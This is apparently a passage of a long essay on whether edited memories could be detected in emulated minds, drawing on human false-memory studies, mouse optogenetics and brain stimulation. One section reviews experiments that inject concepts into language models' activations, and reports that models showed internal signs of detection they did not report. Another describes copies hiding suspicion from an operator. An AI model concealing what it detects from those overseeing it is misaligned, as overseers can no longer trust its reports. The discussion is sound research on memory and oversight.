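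Checking the flagged memories again would also help, if each check were independent of the others. At the original rates, about 25 sound memories would still be flagged after a second check and about one after a third. A memory flagged all three times would have about a 33% chance of being the edited one, but there would also be a 39% chance that the edited memory had passed at least one check and been missed.

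Recalling a memory again does not independently check it, because a false memory that felt clear the first time will probably feel clear the next time. A record that the editor could not reach, or another person's account of the event, would be a much more independent check.

### What constant doubt costs

Someone who took all 500 flags seriously would doubt many true memories. Psychologists call deep doubt about one's own memory "memory distrust". It can be a lasting trait or a reaction to a particular situation, such as a police interview. People with memory distrust may worry that they forget things or confuse real events with dreams and imagination.

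Dudek and Polczyk review the links between memory distrust and other problems. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder doubt their memory of what they have just done, so they check repeatedly whether they did it. People who distrust their memories also tend to have lower self-esteem, although it isn't clear which leads to the other. In experiments, they have been more likely to accept misinformation and to make false confessions. This makes sense, because people who don't trust their own memory have to rely on what others tell them.

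The case of Paul Ingram is an extreme example. When his daughters accused him of sexual abuse, he remembered none, but he was sure they wouldn't lie and came to believe he might have repressed the memories. He began to confess, at first without details. After picturing scenes that detectives suggested, he described crimes that had never happened.

Distrusting their memories does not make people more suggestible in every way. Dudek and Polczyk asked 279 people to imagine childhood events after leading half of them to doubt their memories. The doubters became no more confident than the others that the imagined events had happened. Distrust seems more dangerous when someone else offers an account to replace the memory. An emulation that learned to distrust its memories might have to ask the operator of its computer what had happened, and the operator might have changed those memories.

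## What happens when a memory is written directly instead of suggested?

Suggestion gives people a chance to reject the false material. Giving a drug after a reminder doesn't give them that chance, but at most it weakens an existing memory. Nobody has yet written a chosen memory into a person's brain. The closest experiments have been in mice, whose brain cells researchers can switch on with light.

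### Tagging the cells behind a memory

Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used mice whose neurons made a light-sensitive protein after being active. A neuron with this protein fires when blue light reaches it through a thin optical fibre. An antibiotic in the food, doxycycline, stops neurons from making the protein, so the researchers could choose which experience to tag:

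1. They took a mouse off the antibiotic and let it explore a new box. Neurons that were active during the visit made the protein.
2. They put the mouse back on the antibiotic, so later experiences tagged no more cells.
3. Whenever they turned on the light, the tagged cells fired again, wherever the mouse was.

They did this in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where two different boxes activate almost entirely different cells. The same laboratory had already tagged cells while mice were learning to fear a place. Switching those cells on later was enough to make the mice freeze, a sign of fear.

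### Fear of the wrong box

To create a false memory, Ramirez and colleagues tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored box A, where nothing bad happened. The next day they shocked the mouse's feet in a different box, B, while using light to keep the tagged cells firing. If this made the mouse remember box A, it might connect the shocks with that box too.

| Box | What happened there | How the mice behaved later |
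|---|---|---|
| A | They explored it while the researchers tagged the active cells | Froze more than before |
| B | They received shocks while the light reactivated the cells for A | Froze, but less than mice that received shocks without the light |
| C | They received no shocks | Froze no more than before |
| D | It was new to them | Froze about 25% of the time with the light on, and hardly at all with it off |

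The groups were small, with eight mice in the first experiment and 11 in the second, but the controls were good. Mice without the light-sensitive protein did not come to fear box A after the same procedure, and neither did mice that had the protein but received no light during the shocks. When the researchers tagged the cells for box C instead, the mice froze in C and not in A. In another test with two chambers, mice avoided the one for which the researchers had tagged cells, while control mice spent equal time in both.

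The method produced false fear when it targeted cells in the dentate gyrus, but not in CA1, another part of the hippocampus. In CA1, about 30% of the active cells were the same for two different boxes, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. An earlier team used a drug to reactivate tagged cells across the whole forebrain for much longer. Their mice did not become more afraid of either box by itself, and showed the memory only when features of both boxes were present together.

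Even the moment of tagging can matter. In the newer experiment, *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, researchers tagged cells at different points while mice learned to fear a shock. The next day, activating the tagged cells with light made the mice freeze in a neutral box if those cells had been active during the shock or while the mice were freezing. Activating cells tagged just before the shock didn't have this effect, although a similar number had been tagged.

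Most of the false memory in the 2013 experiment was true. The mice had visited box A and had received shocks, but not in box A. Some of the false memories in the mall replication may also have mixed true and false parts.

### A smell the mouse had never met

In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) replaced both parts of the experience with light. According to The Scientist's *Messing with a Mouse's Memory*, they made the neurons that detect acetophenone, a chemical with an orange-like smell, respond to blue light. Instead of giving the mice a shock or a treat, they stimulated one of two pathways into the ventral tegmental area, a deep brain region that helps animals learn what is good or bad for them. One pathway produces aversion and the other reward.

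The mice then entered a box with acetophenone, which smells of orange, at one end and carvone, which smells spicy, at the other. Dance's *How Manipulating Rodent Memories Can Elucidate Neurological Function* describes a mouse heading for the acetophenone as if it remembered something good, although it had never smelled it before. Mice trained using the aversive pathway avoided the smell. The training worked only if the two kinds of stimulation went together. The artificial memory, like a real odour memory, needed a working amygdala.

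Real acetophenone activates several clusters of nerve endings in the mouse's brain, but the light used to create the artificial smell activated only one. That was apparently enough for the mice to treat the real smell as the one they had learned about.

A newer study, *Fat sensory cues in early life program central response to food*, used parts of the same design but paired an artificial smell with real food. Researchers activated another group of acetophenone-sensitive neurons with light while mice ate a sugary, fatty pellet. The mice later preferred acetophenone to a different odour, while control mice without the light-sensitive protein had no preference.

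Another team applied the method of Ramirez and colleagues to a memory from infancy, which mice, like people, normally lose. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, the researchers tagged the cells that held the memory of a box mice had explored at 17 days old. At 63 days, they reactivated those cells while giving the mice shocks somewhere else. The adult mice then froze in the box from their infancy, so the false association also made the lost memory accessible again. The review *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* lists an experiment by Guskjolen and colleagues in which light alone brought back forgotten infant memories.

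These results are encouraging for recovery, since a memory can still be in the brain long after an animal stops showing any sign of it. But researchers had to tag the right cells in advance and switch them on, because the mice could not have retrieved the memory just by trying harder to remember.

In all of these experiments, the researchers made cells fire, and the mouse's brain then altered its own connections, much as it would after a real event. An operator editing an emulation could skip this learning and change the connections directly.

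### What freezing can and cannot show

A mouse that freezes in box A but not in box C must have learned something specific to box A. Ramirez and colleagues also found more amygdala activity when mice recalled either the false fear or a real one than when they explored a neutral box. The false memory therefore affects the mouse's behaviour, and at least part of its brain, much as a true one does.

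Freezing does not show what the mouse remembers. The animal might re-experience a shock in box A, or it might only sense that the box is dangerous. Psychologists can separate recollection from belief in people by asking questions, but a mouse could behave the same way in both cases.

It is even harder to tell whether a mouse noticed anything odd, because a mouse that somehow found its fear of box A strange would still have good reason to freeze there. Similarly, someone who suspects that the milk has gone off, but can't say why, will probably pour it away, just as someone who is certain would. Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* describes the artificial odour memory as "indistinguishable" from a natural one in how the animals retained and recalled it. That is true of what the researchers could observe, but it doesn't show whether the mouse could tell the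 difference.

Mice froze less than usual in box B, even though they really had received shocks there. Ramirez and colleagues offer a simpler explanation than doubt. When two signals come with the same shock, animals often learn less about each, and these mice were in box B while the light was activating their memory of box A.

### Memories evoked by an electrode

Unlike mice, people can describe what happens when someone stimulates their brain. From the 1930s, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield operated on awake epilepsy patients, using a weak electric current to map the brain before removing any tissue. *Brain stimulation and elicited memories* (Sjöberg, 2022) describes probably the first case of an evoked memory, in 1934. When Penfield stimulated the temporal lobe of a 14-year-old girl, she heard a crowd shouting at her for doing something wrong. When he asked about it, she said she could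 hear her mother and brothers.

Penfield thought the current replayed a stretch of the patient's past, like a strip of film. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1967 that a scene can be vivid and familiar without being accurate, and compared the reports to dreams. Later evidence does not fit Penfield's view well. Curot, Busigny and colleagues (2017), in *Memory scrutinized through electrical brain stimulation*, reviewed 80 years of cases and found that most of the evoked memories had little detail and only a few were of particular events.

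Evoked memories are also uncommon. Sjöberg puts the published total at about 112 patients. In *Explaining How Brain Stimulation Can Evoke Memories*, Jacobs, Lega and Anderson cite Penfield's final summary of his cases, which gives a rate of 8% among patients who had this kind of mapping. Novitskaya and Schulze-Bonhage (2026) found the same rate in a German study, *Direct cortical stimulation–evoked symptoms in the human temporal pole*. They stimulated the tip of the temporal lobe 157 times in 50 patients, and four reported flashbacks or déjà vu. More than three times as many felt pain, mostly in the head or face.

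The highest rate of flashbacks comes from a trial in people with Alzheimer's disease, where 20 of 42 patients (48%) reported them when doctors stimulated the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus. The rate may be so high partly because the doctors tried many settings on each patient. *Optimal deep brain stimulation sites and networks for stimulation of the fornix* reports on 39 patients who each went through about 53 settings on average. Only 66 of the 2,054 settings (3%) produced a flashback. Sjöberg adds that patients in a trial about memory may have expected to remember things.

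### Are the evoked memories real?

Sjöberg argues that many evoked memories are failures of source monitoring. The girl's electrode was next to the part of the brain that processes sound, so the current may have produced a vague noise that she interpreted as voices and then, when Penfield questioned her, as her family. In the fornix trial, one patient stimulated at 7 volts had a general idea of helping someone find something on his property. At 10 volts, he added that it happened at night around Halloween. The stronger current may have improved his recall, but people in the mall studies also added details when interviewers repeatedly asked them about an event that never happened.

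A controlled experiment by Fried and colleagues supports this view. Patients saw faces and slanted lines, then tried to pick them out from several options. Stimulating the upper temporal lobe while they were choosing made them more likely to pick ones they had not seen. An electric current can therefore make a person claim to recognise something new. No one can tell how many of the remembered scenes were accurate, because there are no recordings of the original events to compare with what the patients said.

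Jacobs and colleagues found that at least one patient's evoked memories had something in common with normal remembering. Stimulating one point in his left temporal lobe made him think of high school, and did so again 14 days later. The researchers then asked him 32 questions ten times each, without stimulation. Only the electrode that had evoked the memories recorded different activity for questions about high school. The neurons there were less active for those questions. The current probably quietened them too, so it may have partly imitated what his brain did when he remembered high school by himself. This makes it more likely that he was really remembering, though it isn't evidence that every detail was right.

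Penfield's results are oddly hard to find in modern operations. In *Awake Craniotomy and Memory Induction Through Electrical Stimulation*, Curot, Roux and colleagues (2020) found no surgical report since his of memories evoked during awake surgery. They suspect the main reasons are changes in anaesthetics, electrical settings and the time surgeons spend questioning patients. Sjöberg thinks the questioning itself may have helped create the memories. A patient told by a famous brain surgeon that the current brings back the past has good reason to interpret a strange image as a memory.

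### Do patients know where the memory came from?

Patients can't feel the current in their brain, so they have to judge from what comes to mind. One of Penfield's patients heard music and was convinced there was a radio in the operating theatre. Usually, though, his patients still knew they were in an operating room while they experienced a scene from elsewhere. They also knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brain, which gave them a strong hint about where the scene came from.

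The man who remembered high school came closer to noticing by himself. He knew he was being stimulated, but nobody had told him to expect memories, and he asked, "Why is this suddenly popping in my head?" He was surprised that the memories had come for no reason, but he didn't suggest that they were false, and they may well have been true. A false memory that stayed in storage until a relevant question came up would not give this clue, because the question would explain why he remembered it.

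Experience can help people recognise an artificial memory. Of the four patients in the German study who had flashbacks or déjà vu, three knew the feeling from their own seizures. They had already learned that their brains sometimes produced it for no good reason. The study does not report what they thought the first time they felt it.

Déjà vu might be the best evidence that people can detect a false signal from their own memory. The review *Non-ictal, interictal and ictal déjà vu* gives the standard definition, a feeling of familiarity that the person finds "subjectively inappropriate". For example, someone walks into a house for the first time and feels sure they have been there before, but knows they can't have been. Most people have déjà vu at least once. Doctors can also produce it, most easily by stimulating the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, according to *Déjà vu induced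 by direct intracerebral stimulations studies*.

But this definition includes only the cases that people catch. If a new house felt familiar and the visitor had no reason to doubt it, they would believe they had been there before, and nobody would call it déjà vu. Déjà vu therefore shows that people sometimes notice false familiarity, but not how often they miss it.

### Asking a language model

Language models are the only digital systems in which researchers have directly inserted content and then asked the system whether it noticed. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text) associated with a word such as "poetry", then added that pattern while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought. The model had been told that injections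 might occur. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers (4%) showed signs of awareness. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's own reply. The model usually called the word an accident, but if Lindsey also injected the idea of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional. This somewhat resembles choice blindness, except that Lindsey changed the model's internal state as well as the record of what it said.

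Later work suggests that a model may detect more than it reports. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model reported only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by 0.6%. Even when it denied an injection, its internal activity showed signs of detection. The higher rate followed a strong hint, as did those in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), where models were told that half of the trials contain an injected thought. Lindsey cautions that the setting is unnatural, that the mechanism may be quite shallow, and that models may make up details about how an injection feels. The biggest limitation for questions about memory is that an injected activation is a passing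 state, more like the current from an electrode than a stored memory. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers set during training. Changing those could alter what the model recalls without adding any unusual activity for it to detect. A 20% detection rate for injected thoughts is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would notice altered weights.

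## Do findings about suggestion carry over to edits of an emulated mind?

The argument from human memory holds that people reconstruct their memories and rarely notice the errors, and that an emulation of a person would do the same. The evidence for it has to come from studies of suggestion, because nobody has edited a human memory directly.

The premise that people reconstruct their memories has good support, as long as it allows that memory is usually accurate. But the argument may not need it. A mind that stored its past as a perfect recording would be just as easy to fool if someone could change the recording, and perhaps easier, since it would have little reason to check one memory against another. Reconstruction could make an edit easier or harder to notice. An editor could write a few fragments and let the person's brain fill in the rest, but someone who rebuilds a scene from many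 sources may also find that two of them disagree.

### What the human evidence leaves out

The claim that people seldom suspect interference with their memory unless given a hint has better support than the broader premise that they rarely notice errors. People in the kidnapping study corrected most of their altered answers, although they usually blamed their own carelessness. An emulation with the same habit might reject a false memory without ever complaining about the operator.

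Even the narrower claim rests mostly on harmless, believable events, and believability matters. For *The Effect of Plausibility and Suggested Event Frequency on the Implantation*, Moldoveanu, Shahvaroughi and colleagues (2026) asked 855 people which of 20 childhood events had happened to them. A week later, 103 of them saw a list of five events they had supposedly reported, including one they had denied. Dolan (2026) gives the details in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*. The false event was either losing a toy or almost drowning in the ocean. When the list said it had happened once, 52% of people came to believe they had lost a toy, but only 10% came to believe they had almost drowned. False memories were less common, at 9% to 16% before people imagined the event, and did not clearly depend on plausibility. The groups had only 22 to 30 people each,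 and some of those who believed they had lost a toy may really have lost one and forgotten it.

An operator would usually want to edit memories of recent decisions that matter to an adult, such as refusing a job, rather than childhood events such as losing a toy. Adults also remember so little from age five that they have few memories to contradict a false story about it, while someone who refused a job last month probably remembers the days around it. Experiments on recent events have mostly used trivial material, such as simple actions in a doctored video.

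There is some evidence that false memories of distressing events can also last until something outside the person contradicts them. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, a review of studies, covers people who came to remember being abused and later withdrew the claim, mainly because of outside evidence, such as media reports, and what other people told them. *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them* (Burnell, Nash and colleagues, 2022) describes a man who vividly remembered a piece of metal flying into his eye and doctors saying they could not remove it. A few years later, a doctor told him there was no metal there. But these are only the cases that came to light, so they cannot show how many people catch such an error by themselves within a day. A retraction also doesn't prove that the memory was false.

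The volunteers were not typical of the population, let alone of emulations. In the mall replication by Murphy and colleagues, participants were 25 years old on average, and most came from the student researchers' personal networks. In *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulations, Hanson (2016) expects most emulations to be copies of about 1,000 extremely productive people, as exceptional as today's Olympic champions. Nobody has tested false memories in such a group. Higher ability only partly protects people against misinformation, so there is no good reason to expect these emulations to be immune.

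In the pooled studies, about 70% of people formed no false memory. This is good evidence that suggestion is a weak way to implant memories, but it doesn't show that people would notice a false memory they already had. Many of those who formed none never accepted the story in the first place, and writing a memory directly into an emulated mind would not require persuading anyone. Researchers seldom measure whether people notice false memories, and even the mega-analysis did not score whether people suspected a trick.

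### Would an emulation inherit human memory checking?

By definition, a perfect emulation would be as good at checking its memories as the original person was. Real emulations might be imperfect. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that researchers who mapped a fruit fly larva's brain seem to have missed some connections. Similar gaps in a human scan could erase or distort memories before anyone edited them. Greater detail requires more resources at every stage. For example, halving the time step of a simulation typically doubles the computation. Linssen and Koene therefore expect companies to sell emulations of different quality, and warn that the cheaper ones might be prone to mental disorders, including some that do not exist in nature.

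An emulation with a crude model of brain chemistry might be poor at checking its memories, because this ability seems to depend partly on dopamine. Ordinary tests could easily miss the fault. Like the woman with the small stroke, the emulation might pass recognition tests and still be unable to tell when it had learned something. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation with the original person on a range of tests, such as matching a figure after a delay or retrieving personal memories, but they note that nobody agrees on which tests to use or what score is good enough.

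Scanning errors could also hide an edit. If an emulation knew that the scan had damaged hundreds of its memories, it could attribute an edited memory that seemed wrong to the same damage. But engineers could also give an emulation a way to detect edits that no human has, such as a permanent log of every change to its memory. These possibilities come from reasoning about the technology, and no data favour one over another.

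Hanson expects emulations to stay close to their human originals, because brains will still be too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully beyond a limited set of tweaks. This supports the premise that an emulation would inherit human memory, but engineers who understand too little to redesign that memory may also understand too little to write a convincing event into it. Eckersley and Sandberg think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then become emulations early on. If brains are scanned that early, an operator could run, copy and restore emulations for some time before being able to make precise edits.

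The argument is therefore strongest if emulations remain very human while the methods for editing them become very good. Both could happen, since someone might learn to edit one kind of memory without understanding much else about the brain, or might find edits that work by trial and error.

### Edits that need no persuasion

Many people reject a suggestion because they think it over. In Scientific American, Andrews and Brewin describe participants in the mall replication comparing the story with other times they had been lost, and considering who would have been there and whether it was the right shopping centre. A direct write would add the memory without first presenting it as a claim to consider, which is probably the best reason to think an edit would be harder to notice than a suggestion. This is an inference from how a direct write works, as no one has compared the two in people.

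But an emulation could ask the same questions later, when the memory came to mind. Recollection and belief also seem to depend on different things, so an editor who wrote a vivid scene might not make the emulation believe it. The emulated worker could clearly picture agreeing to the job but think it very unlikely that she would have agreed. She would then have a non-believed memory from the start. To prevent this, the editor would have to choose an event she found plausible, much as an interviewer does, or change her beliefs as well.

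An edit also leaves no suggestion for the person to remember. After the mall replication, people could trace their false memory to the story and the interviews. A warning that a particular witness report is unreliable helps for the same reason, because people can try to separate what they read from what they saw. The emulated worker would have no report or interview to trace the memory to, so even if someone warned her, she could only look for signs in the memory itself.

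An editor could go further and change related memories, or weaken the emulation's ability to check them. Confabulation shows that people can lose much of this ability without feeling that anything is missing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, raise a related worry that someone might change their own motives and then, because of the new motives, be unwilling to change back. An operator could also make a worker so content that she had no wish to investigate her past.

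Such broad changes might hide an edit from the emulation but reveal it to other people. When patients act on their confabulations, the people around them notice. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that most experimental changes to an emulation's software would leave it mentally impaired or ill. He means changes that imitate drugs, brain surgery or different genes, so a small edit to one memory might do less damage, but disabling the ability to check memories sounds more like surgery.

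### Practising on copies

Experimenters cannot reset a volunteer who sees through a deception, but an operator could delete a copy that noticed an edit and try something else on a fresh one. Shulman describes using this method for training, where an organisation would teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep those that did best and delete the rest. Bostrom and Shulman point out that an attacker could also experiment on exact copies to find psychological weaknesses and perfect an attack, which would then work on every copy of the same mind. They do not discuss memory edits in particular, but the method would suit such edits well.

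Suppose an operator designs ten different edits, each with a 30% chance of passing unnoticed, and tries each on a separate copy. The 30% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real figure. If the results are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.7 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 3%. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97

So an emulation that would notice most edits could still be almost certain to miss at least one of the ten, and the operator would use an edit it missed.

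However, independence is doubtful because all ten edits have the same designer and target, so they may fail for the same reason. If the worker told a friend over lunch that she had refused the job, and the operator does not know about the conversation, none of the edits will remove her memory of it. The table shows how much this matters. In every row, the average edit has a 30% chance of passing.

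| How the ten edits are related | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| Each passes or fails independently | 97% |
| For half of all targets, every edit fails; for the other half, each has a 60% chance | 50% |
| All ten pass or all ten fail | 30% |

Trying the same edit on ten identical copies would help even less, because copies that start in the same state and have the same experiences should react in much the same way. But the similarity also means that an edit that works on one copy should work on the original, though it might not work on other minds. Shulman expects some methods of improving emulations to depend on one mind's peculiarities, and the same could be true of methods for deceiving them.

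The operator would also need to know whether a copy had missed the edit or had noticed it and said nothing. In the Tübingen experiments, people seemed to notice many swapped photographs without reporting them. A copy that knew its operator deleted those who complained would have a much stronger reason to keep quiet. Suppose 30 out of 100 edits go unnoticed, and half of the 70 copies that notice say nothing. The operator would count 65 successes, but only 30 of them (46%) would be real.

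Shulman suggests staging situations for copies and observing their software directly, which might reveal a suspicion that a copy was hiding. Experiments with language models give this idea some support, because the models showed internal signs of detection that they did not report. Delayed doubts are harder to test for. A copy that accepts a false memory for an afternoon might question it a month later, so the operator would have to run the test for a simulated month, with believable friends and events. Hanson expects operators to place emulations in simulations they cannot tell from reality, but also expects emulations to suspect a simulation whenever something unusual happens.

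### Would the new memory fit with the rest?

People who accept a suggested event help create the memory by adding a real shop, the right relatives and the feelings they think they would have had, so that it fits what they already know. *Planting False Childhood Memories*, the 1997 study in which nobody accepted a false story about an enema, also tested whether such knowledge matters. Researchers gave 29 Catholic and 22 Jewish high-school students descriptions of two false childhood events, a Catholic ritual and a Jewish one. Seven Catholics and no Jews remembered only the Catholic ritual, three Jews and one Catholic remembered only the Jewish one, and two students remembered both. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people have trouble forming a false memory when they don't know enough to fill in the details.

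An editor who inserts a belief would also have to supply the knowledge that goes with it, or risk a clash with what the mind already believes. In Big Think's *Why We Can’t Think Outside the Belief Box*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a surgeon who wires in the belief that you have an older brother living in Cleveland. When someone asks whether you have siblings, you mention the brother. When they ask his name, you might realise that you have no brother and wonder why you said so, or you might confabulate and say that he is called Alfonso and drives a taxi. Dennett concludes that nobody can insert a single belief on its own, because it has to connect with many others to count as a belief.

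Dennett's thought experiment supports both sides. If the belief disappears as soon as you think about it, the edit has failed, but if you invent Alfonso, you have repaired the edit yourself. The choice blindness experiments suggest that healthy people make such repairs too. A brother is also unusually hard to add, because he should appear in thousands of other memories. Adding a nod of agreement to the memory of a real meeting would require far fewer changes.

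In the mall replication, people with a false memory gave it an average of 4.6 out of 10 for how much it reminded them of other events in their lives, compared with 6.0 for their true memories. This suggests that even memories people had helped to build were somewhat isolated, and one written by a stranger might be more so. But none of these people voiced a suspicion, so isolation does not seem to be enough to reveal that a memory is false.

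How hard it would be to make an edit fit depends partly on how the brain is organised. In a 2016 exchange on a mailing list, Rafal Smigrodzki argued that the brain is made of distinct modules, with several separate forms of memory, so an emulation could isolate its most important personal memories, protect them and clear out the rest. His main evidence was that electrodes and a computer can bypass large parts of the brain and still move a limb. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, replied that the brain may be more like old software, with parts so tangled that programmers struggle to change one without affecting others. He did not think the electrode evidence showed that brains are more modular than ordinary software.

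If Hanson is right, a memory of refusing a job could be linked to a skill the worker practised that day or a dislike of her manager, and deleting it might leave traces. She might feel uneasy around the manager and not know why. That might not make her suspicious, because people often dislike someone without remembering the reason. The experiment that gave mice an artificial odour memory also suggests that an editor may not need to reproduce every part of a natural memory.

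Restoring an emulation from a backup avoids the problem. Everything in a week-old backup fits together because it was a working mind when it was saved. The emulation would have no stray feelings or half-deleted conversations from the missing week, so it could not discover the loss by thinking harder about its past. It could discover it only from outside clues, such as the date, unfamiliar messages, or a friend mentioning something from that week.

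### A mind that expects tampering

The people in the mall studies thought they were helping with research on childhood memory. An emulation would probably know that someone could edit it, and might have heard of others who had been edited, so it would have reason to check a surprising memory more carefully than a volunteer would. The experiments with warnings partly support this, but they also show that a warning is of limited help when it does not say where to look, and knowing that an edit is possible is about as general as a warning can be.

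People also tend to choose poor ways of checking their memories. Wade, Nash and Garry (2014), in *People consider reliability and cost when verifying their autobiographical memories*, found that the cost of a method influenced people's choices significantly more than its reliability. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2017), in *A robust preference for cheap-and-easy strategies over reliable strategies*, found the same preference even in scenarios designed to make people care more about reliability. *Preference for cheap and easy memory verification strategies* asked 535 people to imagine witnessing an accident and then having friends question their memory of it. People who distrusted their memories were not more careful in choosing how to check. These studies asked people what they would do, and they might act differently if they thought someone had really tampered with their memories.

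For an emulation, however, the most reliable check could also be the easiest. Hanson expects emulations to keep audio and video recordings of their lives and reliable records of when they were copied. They could also save an archive copy at least every five minutes of subjective time. An emulation that doubted its memory of last month's meeting might only have to check its records, whereas a human would have to find someone else who was there.

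Bostrom and Shulman suggest a stronger safeguard, in which an earlier saved state of a mind observes the effects of a change and can approve or veto it. A state saved before an edit would still have the original memory, so it could say what was missing. Separate copies of the same person could also help, because they would share every memory from before they split. To hide a change, the operator would have to edit all of them, though an edit perfected on one might well work on the rest.

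Digital storage also allows a check that is impossible with a human brain. If an operator pauses an emulation overnight, its stored memory should be identical in the morning. An outside organisation with a copy from the evening could find any edit by comparing the two files, without interpreting them. An edit made while the emulation was running would be harder to find, since ordinary experience also changes memory. If someone had recorded everything the emulation saw and heard, and the software always produced the same result from the same inputs, the organisation could rerun the period and check whether it ended in the same state. These checks are inferred from how computers work rather than from memory research, and they do not depend on the emulation noticing anything.

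An emulation would still have to decide what to do when its memory conflicted with a record. *Strategies for verifying memories* notes that people sometimes give up a genuine memory because they trust an unreliable source, and sometimes keep a false one despite evidence against it. The emulation should trust recordings and saved copies, like a diary, only if the operator could not alter them.
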